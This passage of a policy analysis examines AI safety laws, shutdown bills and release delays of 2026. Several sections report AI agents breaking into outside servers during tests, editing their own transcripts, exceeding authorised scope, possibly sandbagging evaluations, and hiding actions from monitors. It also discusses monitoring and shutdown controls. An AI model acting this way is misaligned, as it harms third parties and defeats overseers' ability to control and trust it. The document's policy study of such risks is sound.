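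The start date of Illinois's 72-hour rule is also unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary lists the rule among the duties that begin in 2028. But the Act's section on incident reports has no such delay, so as worded, the rule should apply from 1 January 2027.

The public will learn little about individual reports, because both states exempt them from public-records requests. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Those totals should at least show whether companies are using the system.

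#### Internal use, records and shutdown

All three laws cover internal use, though loosely. Large developers must review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines the word. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule they specify. Kwon and Casper add that regulators in California and New York get summaries rather than test data and cannot independently verify them. New York and Illinois, unlike California, require large developers to register, so their regulators at least know whom to ask.

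California and Illinois require a developer that redacts part of a published safety document to keep the full version for five years, and Illinois also requires developers to keep the audit report. Neither law requires a developer to keep logs of what its models did. Anthropic could find its three intrusions months later because it still had the transcripts, but deleting them would not have broken either law.

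California's law has no shutdown requirement, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes. The Illinois law doesn't require a shutdown capability either. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, did require one, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The fines are small for companies of this size. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts California's maximum fine at $1 million per violation. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) puts New York's at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers.

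The federal government may also override the state laws. President Trump signed an executive order with that aim in December 2025. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on oversight of frontier developers, would also bar states from adding their own rules on incident reports and audits.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal for a shutdown capability is H.R. 9917, which Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced on 23 July 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. Otherwise, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he will hold his party's fourth-ranking House post.

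According to Anadolu Agency, a company would build and maintain the means of stopping its own system, and would have to use them when the Department of Homeland Security ordered it to. The department would not get direct access to the company's servers.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in a print dated ten days before introduction, sets two financial tests. The computing used to develop the system must be worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The company must also offer the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or similar means. Publishing weights for download does not clearly meet that last condition, and no developer could shut down the downloaded copies anyway.

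The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. The bill requires it to consider graduated measures based on how serious and urgent a risk is. A company might slow the model's responses, cut its computing power, disable one capability, or suspend or shut down the whole model. It might also move customers to a backup or an earlier version. That option would matter to a hospital whose records system relied on the model, because a sudden shutdown could itself be dangerous.

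Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the department determined that such an incident had occurred, it could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. A company that defied an order for a week could face $140 million in fines.

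Parts of the bill assume that a company has a monitor, though the bill doesn't require one. One kind of covered incident is a model hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism". After an emergency order, the company must also preserve the system's telemetry, meaning its operating records, but the bill doesn't specify which records the company should have been collecting.

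### Would the bill have reached the July breach?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach is a natural case for checking the bill's wording. The agents in the breach ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had not released. Both models probably meet the bill's cost test, as most frontier models would.

The revenue test is harder to apply. The company has to offer "such technology" to others and earn its $500 million from it. OpenAI qualifies if that phrase means a company's AI systems as a whole. If it means each model separately, the research model falls outside the bill because it had no customers, and so does GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. That reading would exempt every new model until at least the January after its release, which is hardly what the bill's sponsors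 intend. The department could fix this when it updates the definitions, but it would be safer for Congress to do it.

The breach would also have to be a covered incident. It probably fits the bill's description of a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer did not intend. But the bill counts such behaviour only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exception is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and would otherwise have to report every time they succeeded.

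OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking part in a structured test the whole time. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents left that environment when they entered Hugging Face's servers. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI has the better case on the current wording, because the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Anadolu Agency concluded that the breach would not necessarily have triggered the bill's powers, and Broadband Breakfast listed the question as unresolved in late November.

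Even if the bill had applied, OpenAI's report would not have been due until 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. Maintaining a shutdown capability might have helped on 19 July, when staff took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. It would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff could have stopped the test but decided to let it continue.

A small change would close the main gap by ending the exception as soon as a system under test affects computers or people outside the test. The exception would still cover controlled experiments, but not the intrusions at Hugging Face and at the three organisations in Anthropic's review. The financial tests would also have to apply to the company, so that unreleased models counted.

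### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly about the organisations that run agents rather than the companies that train models. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) announced it in September 2026. It would give the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write guidance.

That guidance comes closest of the American measures to describing a working monitor. It would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and operates each one, monitor them in real time and revoke their access, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) also lists tamper-proof logs of what agents do, which would make it harder for agents to alter their own transcripts,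 as some did in July.

Most organisations could ignore the guidance, but the bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and run agents. That could spread the safeguards more widely, since a software company that sells to the government often sells the same product to other customers. The benefit to a victim like Hugging Face is less certain. Hugging Face could see what the intruders had done but not whose agents they were. An identity standard is meant to show who is behind an agent, but an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials is unlikely to present a valid identity of its own. Real-time monitoring on the network the agent came from would be more useful, if the organisation running that network had adopted the guidance.

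### Which laws require a working monitor

None of the five enacted laws requires a developer to show that a monitor on its deployed model catches dangerous requests or behaviour. The European Code comes closest. Its signatories commit to monitoring after release and to safeguards that suit the risk, and the Commission can now question whether they have done enough. South Korea requires a system for monitoring safety incidents but doesn't set a standard for it. The three state laws require a plan and a report. The Kill Switch Act would add a means of stopping a model but no duty to detect when that is necessary.

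The Illinois law would need the least rewriting to become a monitoring law, because it already provides for an auditor with access to the company's materials. Legislators could add monitoring to the subjects the framework must cover and have the auditor test the monitor with planted requests. The state would then have evidence of how well the monitor works, and a company could no longer comply by making a vague promise.

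## Kinds of delay, and what the delays of 2026 achieved

Monitoring laws mostly let developers decide when to release a model. Even so, developers held back several models in 2026, and a government order took another offline days after its release.

### What ends a delay

A delay of release can end in five ways, and each has its own weakness.

| Kind of delay | What ends it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
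| Pre-release review | A date | Time runs out before the testers finish |
| Staged release | The developer widens access in steps | The first users are unlike the people who will misuse the model |
| Safety condition | Someone judges that the model or its safeguards are good enough | The developer sets the standard and also marks the test |
| Waiting for a law | The law takes effect | The legislature never passes it |
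| Official clearance | An official approves the release | The official lacks the skill to judge, or decides on political grounds |

Suppose a government has 30 days to test a model, and on day 28 its testers find that the model gives real help with making a pathogen. A rule that sets only a date would let the developer release the model two days later, while a safety condition would delay the release until the developer fixed the problem. But if the testers had finished on day five and found nothing, the date would have held up the release for another 25 days with no benefit. A sensible rule would probably combine a minimum time for testing with a condition that the model has to meet.

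Three other measures are often reported as release delays. A withdrawal takes a model away from people who already have it. Waiting periods before internal use and pauses in training restrict the company's own work and may not affect customers for many months.

The main cases of 2026 include all three of these, along with staged releases and safety conditions, but none involved waiting for a law.

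| Case | Kind of measure | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staged release | Anthropic | About two months from the announcement, or four by Anthropic's count |
| Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawal after release | A government | 18 or 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Staged release | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's August pause | Pause in training | OpenAI | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run |
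| OpenAI's September pause | Pause in training, testing and some internal use | OpenAI | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety condition | OpenAI | No end date |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Staged release | Google | No fixed end date |
| Anthropic's next model | Pause in training | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

### Mythos and the head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave access to a limited group instead of the public. A model that is good at finding security flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and the restriction was supposed to let defenders use it first.

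Defenders need the time because they have to find the flaw, write a fix and persuade people to install it, while an attacker needs only one machine without the fix. Suppose a company finds a flaw in its routers ten days after it gets the model, publishes a fix on day 30, and by day 60 half its customers have installed it. If the model reaches the public on day 20, every router is still open to attack, compared with half of them if it reaches the public on day 60.

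On 9 June the public got Claude Fable 5, a version of the model that The Next Web describes as Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. So the delay produced a safer product as well as a head start.

Amodei claims a longer delay, saying that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). His post on X dated the delay from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the AI companies. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Readers can check the period from April against public announcements, but the February start and the lost lead are Anthropic's own account. The lead is especially hard to check because rivals don't publish what they have in development.

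Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. This weakens the assumption that only defenders had the model, but it doesn't make the restriction worthless, because one group with access is much less dangerous than millions of users. Success would be best measured by the number of serious flaws that defenders fixed before June and that attackers could have found with the public model afterwards, rather than by the length of the delay.

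The role of the organisations with early access was to repair software, and Anthropic still decided whether to release the model. A staged release also doesn't limit what a developer does with the model internally.

### Fable 5 and the difference between delay and withdrawal

A government order took Fable 5 offline on 12 June, three days after its public release. The model had already topped the major benchmarks. Sources differ on whether it stayed offline for 18 or 19 days.

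This is the only case in the table that someone outside the company imposed, and it came after release. The order shows that a government can get a hosted model switched off quickly, but not that it could have judged the model beforehand. If officials had the evidence on 9 June, a review before release would have spared customers the disruption. If they learned something new over the next three days, a review might have missed it.

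The withdrawal was also less disruptive because customers had had little time to build products on Fable 5, and most could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before. The same order a year later would have broken a lot of working software.

Taking a public service offline doesn't by itself stop the company's staff from using the model. An order meant to protect the public from misuse might not need to stop internal use, but an order responding to a model acting on its own would, because most of the intrusions of 2026 began inside the companies that developed the models.

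### What a two-week first stage can find

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a gated group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. Google also restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September.

A stage like this can miss rare but seriously harmful answers. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people get early access and each sends ten messages a week, for a total of 200,000 messages in two weeks. By the same calculation as for tests before release, two weeks without a seriously harmful answer would rule out only rates above about 3 in 200,000. At ChatGPT's scale, that rate could still mean nearly 180,000 such answers a week.

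Even that is optimistic, because it treats the early users as typical. Developers usually choose people they trust, who are the least likely to try to make a weapon or run a fraud. If one public message in ten million is a serious attempt at misuse, the expected number among the first stage's 200,000 messages is 0.02, so that stage would almost certainly contain none.

A small first stage is much better for tuning monitors. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages would produce about 200 false flags in the two weeks, and a few people could read all of them. If the classifier kept stopping virologists, for example, they could notice and correct it before the public gets access. They would learn very little about the attacks it misses, so the developer would still need paid testers to find those.

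Two weeks is also too short for a government to hire staff and set up useful oversight. A testing body could do useful work in that time if it already had trained staff and an agreement with the developer.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face breach. On 18 August the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra. A company can pause training and release a major model in the same fortnight because a model about to be released has usually finished most of its training.

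There was some outside scrutiny while the largest run was on hold. METR spent its six days at OpenAI and published its review of the breach on 26 August. But it was examining one incident, not deciding whether training should restart, and it had no power to extend the pause. The lasting changes were to OpenAI's own safeguards, such as the new rule on chain-of-thought monitoring.

The September pause was, on its face, the broadest halt of the year. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as saying it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, so the pause appeared to cover use inside the company as well as training. It also fit the problem better than a delayed release would have, since OpenAI was worried about what its agents did during training. The Associated Press reported that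 OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a judgment that OpenAI alone would make.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A few days after that pause, on 28 September, news came that OpenAI had halted its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

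This is the year's clearest example of a release that depends on a safety condition, and the delay had no fixed end date. The reason for the delay was the model's own conduct rather than misuse by customers, so better misuse classifiers would not have solved the problem.

The tests were OpenAI's own, but shelving a product a few weeks before its release is expensive, so the decision is some evidence that the concern was genuine. OpenAI could more easily afford the delay because customers still had GPT-6 Astra. A company whose only competitive model had failed the same tests would have been under much more pressure to release it.

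### What Anthropic paused in the summer

Anthropic had its own pause before November. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the intrusions it disclosed in late July. The filing Anthropic made before its IPO describes a narrower pause. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company suspended certain pre-release cybersecurity tests and paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. Much of its other training could have continued.

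Those tests are one way a developer finds out how dangerous a model is, so suspending them, unlike stopping training, leaves the company and any outside reviewer knowing less about the model. The suspension was probably right, because tests with a faulty connection to the internet had led to real break-ins. But it would have been a bad time to release a model with new hacking abilities.

### What Anthropic paused in November

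Amodei's essay of 30 November announced four steps, and each left a good deal of work going.

| Step | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining moved from November to January | The start of pretraining for the next generation of models | Smaller-scale research and development |
| General release paused | Launches of new frontier models to the public | Existing products |
| Internal deployment delayed | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Limited use, with further testing |
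| 14-day wait | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable | Safety, security and alignment work, and all research with older models |

#### The hold on general release

Anthropic paused general releases because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", in Amodei's words as quoted by Johnson.

It is less clear what counted as a new frontier model. Tech Trenches lists the releases of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had "recently" paused general releases. If the pause began after 9 November, it had lasted three weeks at most when he announced it. If it began earlier, Anthropic must have exempted updates to its strongest model lines. That would make the pause much weaker, because a series of updates can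 add up to a new level of capability. A pause on "general" releases also leaves the company free to give a new model to selected customers.

Anthropic could make this step easier to judge by publishing the standard its classifiers failed to meet, and their results once they meet it. An outside test like SecureBio's of GPT-6 Astra, run before and after the improvements, would show what the delay achieved.

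#### Six weeks before pretraining

Anthropic had probably already disclosed the six-week delay in its filing of 26 October, where it said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights and other intellectual property against theft. Tech Trenches treats this and the delay announced in November as the same one, and their length and stage of training match. In the filing, Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Five weeks later Amodei presented the delay as a way of holding Anthropic "to a higher standard of safety". Both descriptions can be true, but security against theft also protects the business, so the delay would have made some commercial sense even without any concern for the public.

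Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest list of uses for the delay. Anthropic has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal. It is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own and improving the tasks and text it trains on. Before adopting major changes to its algorithms, it is also checking whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. That last check may prove the most important for monitoring, because a company that discovers after pretraining that a new design hides the model's reasoning has already spent most of the money.

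Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. That count doesn't show how serious the issues were or how many remain. Amodei thinks the number is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry. If he is right, it is as much evidence of weaknesses in other companies' systems as of progress at Anthropic.

Moving staff could matter more than the six-week delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that build and run its models to safety and security, and Nolan reports that they will stay there indefinitely. More than 100 others are following, including several senior leaders. The postponement delays one training run, but a smaller capabilities team could slow every later model. The effect depends on how many people remain and how much of their work Claude can do, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't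 settle either point.

#### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may become longer. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that safety work can begin as soon as Anthropic approves the model for internal use.

The 14-day wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because staff can keep using the previous model. If the new model would let them work *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days sets research back by about *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. For a 14-day wait, that is a little over two days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and seven if it doubles the speed. The wait slows research more when the jump in capability is bigger, which is useful in a speed limit. But 14 days is a loose limit, especially for a company that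 had said weeks earlier that AI was dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

The time for testing may be worth more than the lost speed. Two weeks lets staff check whether a model misbehaves before it writes code for its successor. That is enough to find some problems, such as the intrusions Anthropic found within about a day of checking its records. It is probably too short to find behaviour that shows up only over weeks of real work, as some of the worst behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model did.

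The exemption for safety work is reasonable, since keeping a better model from the people trying to make it safe would be counterproductive. But the exemption is hard to police. Suppose a team uses the new model to design training that makes Claude follow instructions more reliably. That is alignment research, but it also produces a better coding agent, and Anthropic decides whether it counts as safety work.

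### Checking the delays and counting their cost

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can verify any of this, because outsiders never saw the original November date and will not see when pretraining begins. The objection is mostly right, but stronger against some steps than others. A company that misleads investors in a filing risks legal action, as the newsletter concedes, so the delay to pretraining has some support beyond Amodei's word. The 14-day wait has no such support, and Anthropic hasn't said that anyone will check it or that it will publish a record of which jobs used a new model.

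The delay's effect on Anthropic's lead over Chinese developers is also uncertain. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the delay pushed back the next release by the full six weeks, and Chinese developers kept the same pace, Anthropic would lose between 12% and 23% of such a lead. It might lose less, because research continues during the delay and better preparation may save time later.

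METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, six weeks without progress would forgo as much improvement as twelve weeks would have a year earlier. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times puts the equivalent at about 8 to 18 weeks. These figures are rough upper limits, because the estimate covers only well-specified tasks and progress did not stop during the delay.

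Anthropic's 14-day wait has no effect on its rivals' work. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, the kind of development the wait is supposed to slow.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay, though the rise in Anthropic's share price is limited evidence of this. MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes at the close that day, so funds that track them had to buy the shares. Tech Trenches says it can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay. The price still suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to do serious damage.

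### Whether anyone outside gained more control

Most of the year's delays improved the developers' own safeguards. Anthropic got time to work on classifiers and security, and OpenAI changed how it monitors training. This work is worthwhile, but it doesn't amount to an oversight regime. Anthropic's six-week delay is due to end in January, the month the new Congress first meets, so an oversight law could hardly be ready by then, and the company never said it was waiting for one.

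Outside access improved during the year, though not because of the delays. Anthropic now has *embedded evaluators*, independent assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's study of the pace of research ran from 12 August to 29 October and gave the public an estimate that didn't come from Anthropic's staff. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

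thezvi thinks the promise of employee-like access "has not entirely survived contact with reality", at OpenAI as well as Anthropic. He doesn't put this down to bad faith. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and giving outsiders full access is expensive and annoying. Some checks would need much less than full access, though. An evaluator who could read the logs of Anthropic's computing jobs could see when pretraining started, and whether anyone had used a new model for capabilities research on day nine.

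## The argument for waiting, and the objections

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and a law that lets a government body test it takes effect in September. To justify holding the model back until then, someone has to show five things:

1. Releasing the model could do harm that nobody can undo.
2. By September, people will know something, or have the authority to do something, that makes the harm less likely.
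3. What the public loses by going without the model is worth less than the harm avoided.
4. Rivals will not release something equally dangerous in the meantime.
5. Keeping the model from the public lowers the risk even if the company's own staff go on using it.

A company that waits two weeks can afford to be vague about lost benefits and rivals. A six-month wait needs all five.

### Harm that nobody can undo

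Published weights and a recipe for a pathogen are the clearest examples of what nobody can take back. A company can switch off a hosted model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but that doesn't undo any harm the model has already done.

Some economists prefer holding developers liable for harm to delaying release. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing lines of research and finds that in many scenarios, rules applied after the fact, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test its model without being told to, and harmless models reach the public sooner. But Gans also finds that the best approach depends heavily on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefits.

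Liability works badly for the largest harms. An October opinion article in Common Dreams points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can compensate for the damage. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay at most a fifth, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. This supports waiting where a release could lead to mass deaths or make dangerous weights public, but not holding back every new model, since courts can deal with most harms from chatbots.

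### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general case for waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which dealt with the development of wild land. Someone deciding whether to dam a canyon can wait a year and still build the dam, but can't get the canyon back after building it. If they will learn more about the canyon's worth in the meantime, comparing the expected costs and benefits today understates the case for waiting. It leaves out the *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice open while information arrives, which exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

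Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods if it is safe, but there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it would do permanent harm worth 50.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 | 6 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then release | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 | −2 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, release only if safe | 0.8 × 10 | 8 |
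| Release now, and withdraw a dangerous model after harm worth 10 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 | 14 |

Waiting is better than immediate release only if it provides information. If the company can withdraw a dangerous model before it does much harm, releasing now is better than either kind of wait.

Tests are also imperfect. If they catch a share *d* of dangerous models, the value of waiting is 8 − 10(1 − *d*), which exceeds 6 only when *d* is above 80%. OpenAI has admitted that it probably couldn't reliably catch GPT-6 Astra underperforming on purpose, so this is a serious problem for the argument.

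Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to governments in *Radical Optionality*, arguing that the case for radical efforts to keep options open is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible. But AI developers can't be sure their rivals will also wait, whereas in Arrow and Fisher's example nobody else dams the canyon while its owner waits.

### What economists' models of gradual adoption recommend

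In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a new technology that makes many industries more productive but could cause serious damage through misuse. They assume that nobody knows at the start how dangerous it is and that society learns more over time. They also assume that an industry that depends on the technology may be unable to give it up after a disaster.

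In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later, as people grow more confident that it is safe. Surprisingly, if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too quickly, since they bear only part of the damage.

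Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports the tentative policy conclusion that slower deployment is probably better and that a tax on machine learning combined with limits in particular sectors could work best. Acemoglu and Lensman find that one rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. This finding fits a staged release better than a fixed waiting period, because a general-purpose model that goes on sale to everyone on the same day reaches low-risk and high-risk industries together.

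Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, arrive at a two-step rule. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then uses the results to allow or withdraw the system. A tax equal to the expected harm doesn't work in their model, because developers and the regulator disagree about the risk and the regulator can't see what a developer really expects.

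These theoretical results show what would follow if people learned about the danger in time, but not how quickly anyone learns about frontier models.

### What people would learn

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on the subject, Amodei (2026) says that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have revealed little about such problems. He thinks today's models are a "gold mine" for this research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

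He argues for slower progress in capabilities, which is different from a later release. A company's researchers can study a finished model whether or not the public has it. A delay in release adds time to act on their findings before outsiders can misuse the model.

How much time they need depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much this productivity matters, using a scenario based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival doesn't catch up.

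Without protection, the last model in the scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if a company devotes all its computing to safety research, so the work takes at least 17 months. The schedule allows 30 months, with 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

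If safety research is productive enough, the gain is large. In one policy, the company first puts all its computing into safety research, then follows its original development path while spare computing still goes to safety. Even with productivity near the minimum this policy needs, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed and the originally assumed productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything from the first two years. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison is more useful for understanding how these factors interact than as a forecast.

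Gan's result also depends on what the company does after the wait. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, warns of a "hardware overhang", in which chips accumulate during a delay and allow a sudden jump afterwards. In Gan's scenario, computing quadruples in a year, and research speed rises with the square root of the computing used. A company that resumed after a year with the same share of its computing would therefore begin with research running twice as fast as before. Gan avoids this by holding the company to its old pace, which by then takes an eighth of its computing instead of half. If a rule ended the wait without limiting the company's pace afterwards, much of the time gained could be lost.

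#### Whether the knowledge would be good enough

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably determine a model's future dangers, so a review of each model could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports.

This objection applies more strongly to passed tests than to failed ones. OpenAI's own tests were good enough to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because a model that keeps exceeding its authority in testing is not ready. But a model that passes may be better at hiding the problem. A waiting period is therefore best used to look for reasons not to release a model, without treating the end of the period as proof of safety.

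Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that companies should adopt rough risk-management practices early and revise them often rather than wait for finished methods, because research alone could take decades to produce mature ones. His argument is about these practices, not the release of models. A company could try out a new testing procedure on a model it hasn't released, so his argument doesn't show that the public needs early access.

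### What the public would lose

#### Bostrom's case against long delays

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that waiting is itself dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them. He considers only the interests of people alive today. They have 40 years left on average, but would have about 1,400 after a successful launch, because their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old.

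If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the promised benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

The more useful part of the paper is about when to launch. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years means that about 2.5% of people die each year. Leaving out refinements such as discounting, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than 2.5% of its current value. Suppose a year of safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17%. The chance of success would rise from 80% to 83%, a gain of almost 4%, so waiting is better. If the work would only cut the risk from 5% to 4%, the gain would be about 1%, so launching now is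 better.

Waiting makes little sense if safety progress is very slow, because little improves, and only a short wait is justified if progress is very fast. In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is less than ten years. When he also assumes that researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system, the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. So although the paper is mostly an argument for speed, it supports delaying release better than pausing development.

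The main objection is to its moral premise of counting only existing people, which leaves out everyone whom extinction would prevent from ever living. Bostrom sets that question aside, and notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be best if future generations count. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. People alive today also disagree about how long to wait. Bostrom observes that the old and sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, which makes it hard to justify one group taking the gamble for everyone.

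McAleese makes a related argument that doesn't depend on leaving out future people. If superintelligent AI could protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, delaying it lowers the total risk only when the risk from AI is large compared with the risk from those dangers.

Nearly all releases have much lower stakes than this. If a developer holds back an update for two months, the public misses only the improvement over the old model, which people can still use. But that loss can matter. If a new model sped up medicine enough to prevent one death in 10,000 (an invented figure), a 60-day delay would lead to about 1,000 more deaths. A developer could avoid some of the loss by giving medical researchers access first, as Anthropic did for software defenders with Claude Mythos Preview.

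#### Delays in approving drugs

Critics of delay often point to medicine. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman studied a 1962 American law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked, not only that they were safe. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman blamed the law because he would have expected more new drugs given the size of the market. He estimated that patients' net loss equaled a tax of roughly 5 to 10% on prescriptions.

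Later work weakened parts of this conclusion. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared drug research in the United States and Britain. They found that its productivity fell during the 1960s by a factor of about three in Britain and six in the United States. The law may explain why the American decline was steeper, but it can't explain the decline the two countries shared. Peltzman had also concluded that patients wasted little on useless drugs before 1962, but a government review of drugs approved in those years found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

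Defenders of regulation cite thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An American official, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the US market by asking for more evidence. But she did so under the earlier safety law, so the case supports the power to hold back a product more than it supports the extra requirement that Peltzman criticised.

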